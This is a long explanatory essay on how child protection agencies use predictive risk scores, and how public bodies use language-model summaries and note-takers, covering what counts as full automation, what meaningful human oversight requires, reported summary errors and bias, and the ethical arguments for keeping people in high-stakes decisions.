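# Why high-stakes public decisions are not fully automated, and what human-AI collaboration requires instead

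## How child protection agencies decide which reports to investigate, and where algorithms come in

A public decision is fully automated when a computer system's output takes effect without a person judging the case. In decision support, the system informs a person or a team, who then decide. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes how American agencies use algorithms when choosing which neighborhoods to police, whom to offer public housing or unemployment benefits, and which reports of child abuse to investigate. Child protection agencies that use algorithms when deciding whether to investigate have used them only as decision support.

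Child protection agencies, known in the United States as Child Protective Services, handle about four million calls a year concerning roughly a tenth of the country's children. These figures come from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a randomized trial in Colorado of an algorithm for screening such calls. The calls allege abuse, meaning direct harm to a child, or neglect, which covers failing to protect a child from danger or to meet the child's medical and developmental needs. Agencies cannot visit every family, so someone has to decide which reports to investigate.

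### From the phone call to the court

A case starts when someone makes a report to a hotline, where a worker writes down the allegation. In the Colorado trial county, three quarters of reports come from people legally required to report suspicions, such as school employees, police officers and medical staff. The report, which agencies call a referral, then usually goes to a team that meets the next weekday morning.

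Colorado counties call this meeting a RED team, for "review, evaluate and direct". *RED Team*, a Colorado handout on the method, describes a team of three to five staff, including at least one supervisor, each with a role: one facilitates, one reads the referrals aloud, and one takes notes. The team identifies what abuse or neglect the caller alleges, then decides whether it meets the criteria for a response and how fast a caseworker should respond. In the trial county, teams have about five members drawn from a pool of some 170 workers, so the membership changes from day to day.

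Staff decide quickly whether to investigate a report. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 videotaped meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 referrals. Each referral took between one and 40 minutes, with an average of 12.15. Staff spent about three minutes on the family's earlier contact with the agency and the courts, four and a half on the new report, and a little under three on their first deliberation. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners and their supervisors make more than 80 such decisions a day.

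The team either screens the referral in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screens it out. The trial county screens in about 30 percent of referrals. *When Help Comes Home, Part 4* (Project Milk Carton, 2026) reports a federal figure of 47.1 percent for the whole country in 2024. Some screened-out families are offered voluntary services or visited by the police. The rest are not contacted, and many never learn that anyone reported them.

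An investigator visits the home and talks to the child, the alleged perpetrator and the person who called. The investigator has 60 days to complete forms on risk and safety, then decides whether the evidence supports the allegation and can recommend services or, in extreme situations, removal into foster care. About 3 percent of investigated children in the trial county enter foster care within 90 days. That is roughly 1 percent of all children reported, because only some reports are investigated.

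Clinicians and lawyers mostly become involved after the investigation. Saxena and Guha spent two years studying a Wisconsin agency that takes over a case once investigators have confirmed maltreatment. A case manager there handles about 20 cases, with support from colleagues trained in social work, family psychology, medicine and law. A clinical therapist assesses mental health. The staff make recommendations, but the court, which also hears from a district attorney and the parents' attorney, decides whether a child goes home, moves to a guardian or joins an adoptive family.

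Saxena and Guha report that most case managers quit within their first two years, which is about how long it takes to learn the job, according to research they cite. The 20 people they interviewed had between two and 30 years in the field. Because they were chosen for their experience, a typical team is probably less experienced.

### What the law leaves to judgment

For some referrals, the law determines whether the agency investigates. Colorado law requires an investigation when a caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the agency has never heard of the family. It also bars an investigation when the new allegation, if true, would not amount to abuse or neglect, no matter how long the family's file is.

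Between those poles, staff have discretion to judge how a rule applies to a particular case. The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for officials such as social workers, teachers and police officers, who deal directly with the public and interpret policy case by case. A program director at the Wisconsin agency told Saxena and Guha, "All government policy and regulation is contradictory. That's why we exist."

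The Douglas County transcripts contain few easy cases. Callers leave out key details or do not know them. Divorcing parents accuse each other. Some families have such long histories with the agency that staff struggle to find the pattern that matters. Even when the facts are clear, the team has to judge whether they are serious enough to investigate.

Discretion lets staff adapt a general rule to an unusual case, but it also means that two teams may treat the same case differently. *Audit Finds Issues with Colorado's Child Welfare Safety and Risk Assessment Tools* (Steffen, 2026) describes an independent audit, released by Colorado's child protection ombudsman in March 2026, which found that caseworkers applied the state's safety and risk forms inconsistently. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives inconsistency between screeners as one reason for adopting an algorithm. Before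 then, its screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. The Centre for Social Data Analytics (2020), a New Zealand research group that builds these tools, found much the same pattern when it scored old referrals from Douglas County. The Allegheny and Douglas findings both judge staff decisions against a model's risk ranking of families, so they show that staff and model disagreed, but they show staff error only to the extent that the model was right.

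### Two ways to be wrong

A screening team can send an investigator to a family where nobody is harming the child (a false positive) or screen out a report about a child who is in danger (a false negative).

A needless investigation puts a family through an official's visit, questions to the children, and the fear of losing them. Nationally, agencies find only about one in six children in accepted reports to be victims, according to Project Milk Carton's account of the federal data. The other cases may still have warranted a visit, since evidence can be missing and some states handle many families through an assessment that produces no finding. The burden of investigations also falls unevenly. Among families in the Colorado trial whose teams saw no score, staff investigated Black children at much higher rates than others, even after Grimon and Mills accounted for underlying risk factors.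 Needless investigations also harm other children by taking up time that investigators could spend on those in danger.

When an agency misses a case, the child is the one harmed. Using California records from 2014 to 2019, Grimon and Mills calculate that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had an earlier report that the agency did not investigate. Focal News' *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (2026) reported that dozens of Kentucky children died or nearly died after officials had screened out earlier reports about them. Needless investigations of individual families seldom make the news, though agencies do face public criticism both for wrongly removing children and for failing to protect them.

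An agency that simply investigates more families will miss fewer children in danger but make more needless visits, and investigating fewer families has the opposite effect. An agency can reduce both mistakes at once only by sorting reports more accurately, which the designers of these algorithms offer to help it do.

### How a predictive risk model turns records into a score

A predictive risk model uses statistical patterns in past records to estimate how likely a later event is. The model in the Colorado trial county illustrates the steps.

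The developers began with about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014, each pairing a child with a referral. For each record, they assembled several hundred facts the state already held: demographics (excluding race, ethnicity and disability), the household's earlier contact with child protection, and some records from other social services. The earlier contact provides most of the predictive power.

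The developers next needed an outcome to predict. No database records which children suffered harm, only what agencies noticed and did. They therefore chose removal from home within two years of the referral as a proxy, or recorded stand-in, for harm. Removal is a firmer sign of serious concern than most others in the files, but it is an imperfect measure of harm because it is an action the authorities take.

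Then they fitted a logistic regression, a formula that converts a weighted sum of facts into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a fact about the child or household, such as the number of earlier referrals, and each b is the weight on that fact. The model is fitted by finding the weights that best match what happened to the children in the old records. The variant used here, LASSO, adds a penalty that grows with the total size of the weights, so facts that contribute little get a weight of zero and drop out. The developers chose it over two more complex methods because it runs faster.

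Finally, the software sorts the probabilities into 20 bands and shows staff the band number, from 1 to 20, as the risk score.

The score does not reflect the new allegation, because state servers do not hold the text of incoming calls. Two children with identical records get the same score whether the caller describes a broken arm or a missed dental appointment. The score summarizes past records, nearly all of which staff could already look up, and staff have to assess the new allegation themselves.

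The usual measure of how well such a model ranks people is the AUC, or "area under the curve". If one child who entered foster care within two years and one who did not are picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the model assigned the higher risk to the child who entered care. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The Colorado model has an AUC of 0.76, so it ranks the pair correctly about three times in four. Allegheny County's model had an AUC of 0.72, according to an internal report from 2019.

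A good ranking can still leave a great deal of uncertainty about any one child. The screen in the trial county also displays the predicted chance of removal at each score:

| Risk score | Of 100 children, enter foster care within two years | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fewer than 1 | more than 99 |
| 15 | 14 | 86 |
| 20 | 48 | 52 |

If the agency treated every score of 20, the highest possible, as a prediction of removal and acted on it, it would be wrong about 52 of every 100 of those children, who never enter foster care in the period the model covers. It would also miss every child with a lower score who later entered care. Lowering the threshold to 15 would catch more of them, but would also include a group in which 86 of every 100 children do not enter care. The regression can't determine where to set the threshold, because that depends on how many needless visits are justified to avoid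 missing one child.

The 52 in the table who were not removed were not necessarily safe all along. Some may have suffered harm that no one discovered, or may have stayed at home because help arrived in time. A score is a position in a ranking, and the chance of removal it corresponds to varies by place. In Douglas County, at the time of the recorded meetings, a score of 20 corresponded to a 35 percent chance of removal.

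### Four tools, and where agencies use them in 2026

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since 2016, was the first such tool in American public child welfare. Its developers used nearly 77,000 referrals and 800 pieces of administrative data. An early version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the county dropped that prediction because a repeat report can reflect things other than serious abuse. Call screeners generate the tool's score after checking the details of a report. If the score is very high or very low, the software fills in a default decision that a supervisor can change.

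The Douglas County Decision Aide uses 460 predictors and was built from records of the Denver area outside Douglas County. Teams first discuss a referral without the score, then look up the score and consider it in their final decision. Eiermann and colleagues made their transcripts soon after the county introduced the tool, when staff were still getting used to it.

Grimon and Mills do not name the Colorado county where they ran their trial, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies it as Larimer County. The trial included 4,681 children and, for 17 months from November 2020, randomized whether the team handling a family could see the score. Teams did not have to consult the score, but the notes show that they did in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could.

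Northampton County, also in Pennsylvania, has a Decision Aid Tool built on its own child welfare database. According to Safe and Stable Futures, an advocacy group that favors such models, the tool supports hotline screening and later quality checks. Jason Baron, an economist at Duke University, ran a randomized trial there in which a high score prompted supervisors and caseworkers to pay closer attention to a family. In StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Baron says the tool complements human expertise and does not prescribe any action.

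Beyond these four, Arapahoe County in Colorado has a model, and Idaho has introduced one statewide. Los Angeles County's child welfare department has been expanding a pilot since 2021 and added the last office, West Los Angeles, in June 2026 (Los Angeles County DCFS, 2026). That model helps supervisors oversee investigations already under way. StateScoop also lists New York City and Oregon as users, although Saxena and Guha report that Oregon stopped using its tool in June 2022. Illinois and Los Angeles each shut down a program, though Los Angeles later tried again. Most American agencies use no predictive risk model for screening, and many rely on checklists that staff fill in by hand.

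### Where the case against full automation comes from

Saxena and Guha write that in settings like child welfare, full automation is "not desirable because of ethical, legal, and safety concerns" about such high-stakes decisions. They add that child welfare staff decide in teams whose members have different levels of expertise, and that this makes the field a good place to study how people reason with an algorithm.

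For the first claim they cite Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of experiments in which people made decisions with a machine's help. Lai and colleagues make a similar but milder claim, that full automation is "often" undesirable in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare, and add that leaving everything to people can be slow and inaccurate. The one reason they give against full automation is the hazardous consequences of failure. Their survey could not have tested the claim, because they excluded studies of automation. The claim is a premise of their field, and their evidence concerns what happens once it is accepted.

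Two of the same researchers had made an earlier version of the claim in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). They asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Their model was right 87 percent of the time, while unaided people did about as well as chance. They argued that even a model this accurate should not act alone in such matters, for ethical and legal reasons, but did not yet cite safety. They thought a government should not have the power to block information automatically, and they based the legal reason on a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on risk scores in criminal sentencing. Applying either reason to a child abuse hotline would require further argument.

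Saxena and Guha had their own evidence for the claim about teams, because Saxena sat in on 80 team meetings at the Wisconsin agency. But state staff screen the hotline calls there, and the researchers had no access to that step. The two algorithms they studied closely help plan care for children already in the system, so the meetings they watched came after the decision to investigate.

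## What counts as full automation, and what counts as a human decision

A person can take part in a decision without judging the case. Suppose a computer proposes which child abuse reports to close, and a clerk has to press "approve" each time. The clerk takes part in every decision but may never read a report. Telling full automation from decision support requires asking what the person does and what would happen if they did nothing.

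### Five ways to use software in screening

Software can play a larger or smaller part in screening a referral:

| Arrangement | Screening example | If staff do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The system decides | Software closes every referral below a set score | The referral stays closed |
| The system decides unless someone objects | Software closes low-scoring referrals at 5 p.m. unless a supervisor pulls them out first | The referral closes at 5 p.m. |
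| The system sets a default | Software fills in "screen in" for the highest scores, and only a supervisor can change it | The default stands |
| The system advises | A team sees a score from 1 to 20 and then decides | The referral waits |
| The system only organizes information | Software gathers a family's earlier referrals on one page | The referral waits |

Child protection agencies have used tools only from the bottom three rows, and one tool can fall into more than one row. Allegheny County's software, for example, sets a default when a score is very high or very low, but only advises on scores in between.

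The bottom row covers very different kinds of software, some of which may be less harmless than they look. A program that writes a paragraph about the family has to leave out most of the file, while one that lists every earlier referral in date order leaves little out.

### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies a person's role in an automated process by whether the process can produce a decision without them. If it cannot, the person is "in the loop", which the paper compares to a gate. If the process runs by default but the person can stop it or change the result, the person is "on the loop", which the paper compares to a switch.

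An approval requirement and a veto window both let a supervisor stop a machine from closing a referral, but they lead to different outcomes when the supervisor is off sick. If closure needs approval, the referral stays open until someone returns, whereas under a veto window it closes once the hours allowed for objection have passed. Baum and Laux point out that a well-known scale of automation from 2000 lists the two as adjacent levels, 5 and 6, as if the machine had gained only a little more authority.

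People can correct a system at different times. A supervisor watching the queue can stop a referral from closing. An analyst who reviews last month's closures can change how the software treats future families, but the review comes too late for a child whose referral has already closed. An official can also write a rule in advance, such as never closing a report about an infant automatically. Baum and Laux count all three as corrective involvement, but only the supervisor can change an individual decision before it takes effect.

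### Present in every case, overseeing nothing

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. An organization has to assign and train people to monitor the system and to intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Baum and Laux, who also worked on that definition, ask in their own paper whether the person overseeing the system is prepared to intervene and in a position to do so.

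The clerk who presses "approve" fails both tests. No referral can close without the clerk, but nobody has asked the clerk to look for errors or provided a way to spot them. If a child later comes to harm, the clerk's name is on the closure. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm they have no power to prevent.

Careful staff can have a similar problem, because each sees only a few cases. If a model began to underrate families from one neighborhood, a screener might notice one odd score, but someone comparing hundreds of cases would be more likely to see the pattern. Baum and Laux add that people who work inside a process lose some of the distance they need to criticize it. They accept that one person may have to do both jobs, but recommend that someone independent also review the system as a whole.

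In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare it to greenwashing because an agency or vendor can use it to reassure the public without explaining what the human does. Their paper is an argument, with no new data on how staff behave. They call for research on how people and machines work together in practice, including who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect.

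### A working test

These accounts overlap enough to suggest a practical test. Someone is meaningfully involved in a decision if that person has:

- the authority to change the result
- the relevant information, including facts the system did not use
- enough time to consider it
- the competence to judge the case and to recognize when the system may be wrong
- a real chance of arriving at a different result

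The same person needs all five. A supervisor who has full authority but sees only the score can do no more than repeat it. Statutes and courts word their own tests differently, and some require less.

The last condition is the hardest to check. Staff who never override a system may be deferring to it, or the system may be right every time, and a count of overrides can't distinguish the two. An agency would learn more by planting some cases with known errors and counting how many its staff catch.

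### Closing low-score referrals automatically

It is easy to argue for closing the lowest-scoring referrals automatically, because very few of these children later enter foster care, and each avoided visit spares a family and frees an investigator's time.

The Colorado score leaves out the new allegation, so an automatic rule would close referrals without considering what the caller described. It would also break Colorado law whenever it closed a referral that clearly alleged sexual abuse, which the agency must investigate. Someone would have to read each report first to pick out the exceptions. A language model could do that reading, but the agency would then depend on a second system whose mistakes nobody was checking.

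The closure of each referral is still fully automated, even though an official chose the cutoff. That official may have had plenty of authority, time and skill, but was deciding a policy and knew nothing about the child in question.

Giving a supervisor a day to object would change little unless something prompted the supervisor to open the file. The family is also unlikely to object, since it may not know about the report. Mistakes would be hard to find because removals usually follow an investigation. If a child's referral was wrongly closed, the records might never show a removal, and the cutoff would look safer than it was.

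### Allegheny County's default

In Allegheny County, the call screener knows what the caller alleged, and the supervisor has the authority to depart from the default. This arrangement meets the test only if the two talk or the supervisor reads what the screener wrote.

A supervisor is a gate if a referral cannot move on until they sign it off, even when the software has filled in the answer, and a switch if the default goes through on its own. Either way, accepting the default is easier, because a supervisor who disagrees has to change the answer and may have to defend the choice later. Staff make dozens of these decisions a day, so small differences in effort could matter.

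The default for high scores is easier to defend than the one for low scores. When a family is wrongly screened in, the visit is intrusive, but the investigator sees the child and can conclude that nothing is wrong. A child who is wrongly screened out gets no second look unless someone calls again. If the county's supervisors had time to read only some of the defaults closely, they would do better to focus on the low scores.

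The law also limits high-score defaults. Colorado allows an investigation only when the allegation would amount to abuse or neglect, so a county there could not automatically send out an investigator for a score of 20 without anyone reading the allegation.

### Automating only favorable decisions

Another proposal is to let software approve applications but leave every refusal to a person. A benefits agency could use software to approve claims that plainly meet the rules and send the rest to an official. The approvals would be fully automated, since no person would judge those claims. The argument for allowing this is that successful claimants get their money sooner and have little reason to want a hearing.

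People whose claims the software did not approve are in a weaker position than they seem, because the official knows the software did not approve them and may start out suspicious. If the software more often fails to recognize valid claims from people with irregular work or missing documents, those people wait longer even if the official eventually approves every claim. The human decision is meaningful only if the official reviews the claim afresh and is free to approve it. People whose claims the software approved also face a risk, since the agency may later demand the money back if the software was wrong.

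In child protection, it is often impossible to say which decision is favorable. Closing a report spares an innocent parent an investigation, but it leaves a mistreated child unprotected. An automatic offer of voluntary help comes closer to being favorable for everyone. Even that has a drawback if accepting help creates a record, because the Colorado model draws some of its data from other social services.

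### When an official reads a summary in place of the file

Language models have made it easy to put software between an official and the evidence without giving it any authority over the outcome. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), a British government body, now does this when deciding who may work with children. Employers report people they believe have harmed or might harm a child, and DBS caseworkers decide whom to bar. Almost 110,000 people are on its barred lists.

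In October 2026 the DBS published a transparency record for a tool that summarizes these reports. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes much of it. One model searches the documents, another describes the images, and a third writes a summary with a citation for each point. The summary is available when a caseworker first opens a case that came through the online portal. According to the DBS, caseworkers "still review the evidence and make all decisions as before."

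Time does not seem to be the main obstacle. About 16 caseworkers handle some 1,200 cases a month, so each handles three or four per working day and has roughly two hours for each if they do nothing else. That may be enough for a short file but not a long one.

The DBS tested the tool on invented data, then 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, then about 140 real cases. It has not published how often the summaries were right. Its record lists over-reliance by caseworkers as a risk, to be handled with training, guidance, management checks and a rule that caseworkers must review the source material. Automated checks also test whether each statement follows from the passages the model received.

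Illingworth points out that those checks can miss an important page that the search step never found. The summary can still be faithful to everything the model received, and every citation can lead to the right place, so the caseworker sees no sign of a gap. Illingworth presents this as a possible failure and does not report a case in which it happened.

Such an omission would matter most if it made someone look safe. When the DBS proposes to bar someone, it sends them the evidence and gives them eight weeks to reply, so they can point out errors. But when a caseworker closes a case at the first look, nobody outside the DBS gets the same chance to point out an omission in the summary.

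#### What the asylum trials measured

Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, has published more about a similar tool for asylum claims, which summarizes interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials in 2024. Specialists read every summary before staff could use it, and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or missed information.

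With the remaining summaries, staff reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 percent. Reviewers who checked a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without the tool. Since specialists had already taken out the faulty summaries, the trial could not show whether staff would have caught them. The evaluators interviewed 11 staff to find out whether they relied on the summaries too much. None felt that a summary had influenced a decision, but people are often poor judges of what has influenced them. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, which made checking slower.

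The ministry gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the ministry has since checked 203 summaries and 45 failed. That is 22 percent, more than double the rate in the trials. The ministry has not published its marking form, so the two rates may not cover the same faults. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* says that specialists checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but it bases its findings on ministers' answers and official documents. It identifies the model as GPT-4o, from 2024. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but that would not help people whose summaries came from GPT-4o.

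The minister Norris (2026) stated in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that decision-makers must read all the evidence in a claim, so officially no one decides from the summary alone. If they do read it all, the summary is a convenience, and much of the time it saves must come from reading the transcript faster. The summary has replaced the file for any decision-maker who doesn't. According to a legal opinion for the Open Rights Group, reported by the immigration law service EIN, the tool writes new text rather than just indexing what is there. Applicants can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary.

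#### When the model writes the file itself

In social work, tools built on language models have begun to record conversations and turn them into case notes that later decision-makers rely on. The Christian charity CARE (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use these tools in social care, citing the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

In CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a February 2026 webinar, Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, described findings from its 39 interviews, mostly with social workers in England and Scotland. Many were enthusiastic, and some said the transcription tools had halved the time they spent on documents. But one found a note that mentioned suicidal thoughts when none had come up in the conversation. Others found wrong names, or remarks about pets and the weather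 where the note should have described parents' fights that were distressing a child.

The social worker caught the invented suicidal thoughts before they reached the official record. Other errors may get through, because the amount of checking varied widely. Some social workers spent two minutes looking for glaring mistakes, while others read line by line and saved no time. None thought that errors remained in their own records, though some had seen them in colleagues' work.

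No one knows how common these errors are. Bruff explained that local authorities mostly measure the time saved, partly because many bought the tools to cope with a shortage of staff. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reported that Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of 20 AI note-takers for doctors on two simulated conversations and found accuracy problems with all 20. That suggests the problem isn't confined to one product, but the tests don't measure the error rate in social work.

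Even a careful reader would miss some distortions. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) describes research in which Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's when it summarized case notes. Each summary could look reasonable on its own, and the bias would be visible only to someone who compared many. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute warns in Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?* that social workers may find this kind of bias harder to spot than a plain error.

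Social workers who check a note of their own meeting can compare it with what they saw and heard. Inspectors can do the same with the output of Ofsted's *AI Writing Assistant (Social Care)*, which drafts three sections of a children's home inspection report from the evidence gathered on the inspection. A DBS caseworker has only the documents, and an official who opens a social worker's note years later may have only the note. If the note is wrong, even an official who carefully reads the whole file will be misled.

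The public cares whether a person checks an AI's work. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note taking* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,127 carers in England read about a care assessment with handwritten notes, AI notes that a social worker had checked, or AI notes with no mention of a check. Jed Meers of the University of York told the CELCIS webinar that ratings fell sharply on almost every measure when no check was mentioned. Checked AI notes scored higher than handwritten ones for transparency, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. Participants who read about checked notes weren't told how thorough the check was, so it could have been a line-by-line reading or a two-minute one.

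#### What a model may overlook

A summary can also be accurate and still miss what an experienced social worker would have noticed. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed involved for so long. Each family had a plan with goals, such as a father learning to control his anger. The researchers had a language model identify which case notes were relevant to these goals, and labeled the notes by hand to check its work.

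The study concluded that such tools could help staff notice progress and gaps, but missed the developments staff most wanted help with, which take social work training to recognize. It tested goal tracking, so it offers only indirect evidence about summaries, and it used Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. Still, it suggests that agencies should test whether each sentence of a summary is true and whether the summary includes what an experienced worker would have picked out.

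#### Who has decided?

An official who reads only a model's summary of a case cannot weigh facts the model left out. The official therefore loses much of the chance of reaching a different result, even with full authority, ample time and years of experience. A person still judges the case, so this is not full automation, but they judge it only from the model's account.

To tell the difference, Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have formed the same judgment independently, with the system merely adding information. Douglas County's teams discuss a referral before they look up the score, so they have their own view to compare with the score. A caseworker who starts from a summary has no such view unless they then read the evidence.

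An agency could test how much this matters by giving one group of caseworkers the file alone and another the file with an unfiltered summary. Some summaries would have known omissions, and the agency would compare which facts each group missed. The Home Office trial had the two groups, but its specialists had removed the summaries that would have made the comparison informative.

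## The ethical arguments for keeping people in the decision

Anyone who opposes full automation on ethical grounds has to say what a family or child would lose if software alone decided which reports to investigate. Critics of predictive risk models have given five main answers, but most were writing about tools that advise staff. An argument can therefore be a sound objection to a particular tool without being a reason to have a person judge every case.

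### What parents and staff told researchers

*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) reports on workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child protection, agency staff and service providers. Much of the participants' unease about algorithms came from distrust of the existing system. The researchers thought greater transparency and better communication could help.

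Chouldechova also worked on *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022), a study of whether agencies should use these models at all. The team ran seven online workshops with 35 people, independently of any agency. Fourteen were parents with experience of the system, and 20 had worked in child protection or studied child social work, with some overlap. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust child protection agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did.

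These figures can't show what parents in general think, because the researchers recruited participants through contacts in social work and an organization that trains parents as advocates. Only one participant was a former foster child, and the study excluded anyone under 18, so it provides little evidence about the views of children, whom a missed case would hurt most.

Five participants said agencies should not fully automate decisions, but few thought a caseworker's judgment offered much protection. Seven doubted that the models would remove workers' biases, because workers could still use their discretion. One, a doctoral student who studies public algorithms, did not want to hand the whole decision to a tool, but wondered whether letting a caseworker overrule it was "a form of bias in itself". Many participants preferred changes that needed no algorithm, such as better training, smaller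 caseloads or money paid directly to families.

A researcher interviewed 13 New York parents for the Social Science Research Council's *biomedical surveillance in the child welfare system*, and only two knew that the city's child protection agency used algorithms. The article also reports that these algorithms draw on more than 260 data points about families, including details of mental health.

The parents' distrust of officials is a difficulty for every argument that relies on officials to protect them.

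### Judging the family's own case

One argument starts from the difference between a family and the other families that resemble it on paper:

1. An investigation uses the state's power against a family.
2. Before using that power, an agency owes the family a judgment of its own circumstances.
3. A risk score only describes what happened to other children with similar records.
4. So an agency that acts on the score alone has not judged the family's circumstances.

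A reviewer chosen by Allegheny County supports the claim about state power. In *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project*, Veale (2019) assessed a different county model, now called Hello Baby, which the county uses to identify families with newborns and offer them voluntary help. Veale thought agencies should take more care over coercive steps such as opening an investigation, which involves "wielding the power of the state against a private citizen".

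The tools now in use fit this description of risk scores. The Colorado score ignores the new allegation, so it can't reflect what has just changed in a family. One parent told Stapleton and colleagues that it was unfair to expect someone to have a child protection case just because six in ten of their neighbors had had one.

People generalize too, though. A screener who worries about a baby with a broken leg is relying on what such injuries have meant in other families. Nobody could judge a family's own case without generalizing. But an official, unlike a fixed formula, can take account of a fact that nobody anticipated, such as a grandmother who moved in last week to look after the children.

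Saxena and Guha make a similar point, drawing on earlier work about "street-level algorithms". They argue that an official can reflect on an unfamiliar case while deciding it, whereas an algorithm may produce an illogical decision and can improve only later, once it has new data. This is a fair criticism of a logistic regression, but it has less force against a language model that reads the caller's account and the family's file, because such a model can respond to facts that its developers never listed.

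Other writers base the argument on dignity. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) argues that calculation cannot capture human dignity, and proposes firm limits on high-stakes automation that apply even when people have nominally consented. On this view, a family deserves a person's attention even if software would reach the right answer. But an official who spends two minutes on a family's file doesn't show them much respect either, so someone could agree that dignity requires a careful and respectful decision and still ask why only a human can make one.

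### Giving reasons a family can answer

A different argument concerns what happens when a family disagrees with the decision:

1. A family should be able to challenge a decision that harms it.
2. It can do so only if someone gives it reasons that it can answer.
3. A risk score comes without such reasons.
4. So an agency should not let a score settle the matter.

The right to challenge a decision is hard to apply when an agency is screening hotline calls. The agency often cannot explain its decision to the family before the first visit, because a parent who is hurting a child could hide the evidence or pressure the child. Families have a stronger ethical claim to an explanation once the investigator has arrived, and the strongest claim when the agency wants to remove a child. Their legal rights are a separate question.

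The claim that scores lack reasons is also open to dispute. Before Allegheny County launched its screening tool in 2016, it commissioned an ethical review from two outside academics, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill. The county published the review in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County DHS, 2017). Dare and Gambrill argued that predictive models are more transparent than the alternatives, because anyone assessing one can work out how often it is likely to be wrong. A regression also has a list of weights, so an analyst can say exactly which facts raised a score, which nobody can do for a supervisor's hunch.

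An error rate is useful to an auditor, but it does not explain why an investigator is at a mother's door. The call screener cannot tell her either. In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), published by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, Gerchick and colleagues audited the Allegheny tool. They note that screeners do not see the facts behind a score and often have to guess what raised it.

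Even if a family sees every fact behind a prediction, it might have nothing to contest. The Allegheny tool uses what its developers call "ever-in" facts, such as whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. A father can correct a false record, but nothing he does will make a true one expire. In a June speech, Glaberson (2026), of the privacy center at Georgetown's law school, connected this kind of prediction to what the scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls "the right to a future tense", meaning people's ability to define themselves by what they might become. A caseworker who sees the old jail record can listen to the father and decide that it no longer matters.

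The best reply is that people can be opaque as well. A screener may unknowingly give a neat reason that had little to do with the decision. An agency could also have software produce written reasons, which a family could answer as easily as an official's. The family would then need someone who will listen to its answer and has the power to change the result. That person could be an official who hears complaints after software makes the first decision.

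Appeals work less well for child welfare reports than for benefits claims, because few of the people affected by a screening decision can complain in time. The family may not know about the report until the investigator arrives, and a small child cannot appeal when the agency closes a report. This argument for a human decision is therefore stronger at the hotline than in an office that notifies every applicant by letter.

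More openness may also be unwelcome. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) describes a scenario from the workshops by Brown and colleagues in which young mothers were offered help such as home visits. Participants approved of the offer, but they saw it as a threat to tell a mother that women like her had a one in five chance of having their child removed, and they were "wholly opposed" to any mention of a statistical tool. Participants in the later workshops wanted rules on how agencies could use the models and more say for affected families, but did not ask for greater transparency.

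### Having someone answerable

Many people feel that a computer cannot be responsible for what happens to a child. Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. When a public decision harms someone, somebody must answer for it by explaining it, accepting any blame and putting things right.
2. Software cannot do this.
3. So a person must make each decision.

The director who approved the software could answer for everything it decided, just as directors already answer for rules that their staff apply, so accountability alone does not require a person to decide each case. One parent in the workshops run by Stapleton and colleagues also placed responsibility with the people behind the software: "Computers don't make decisions; people make decisions and program the computers".

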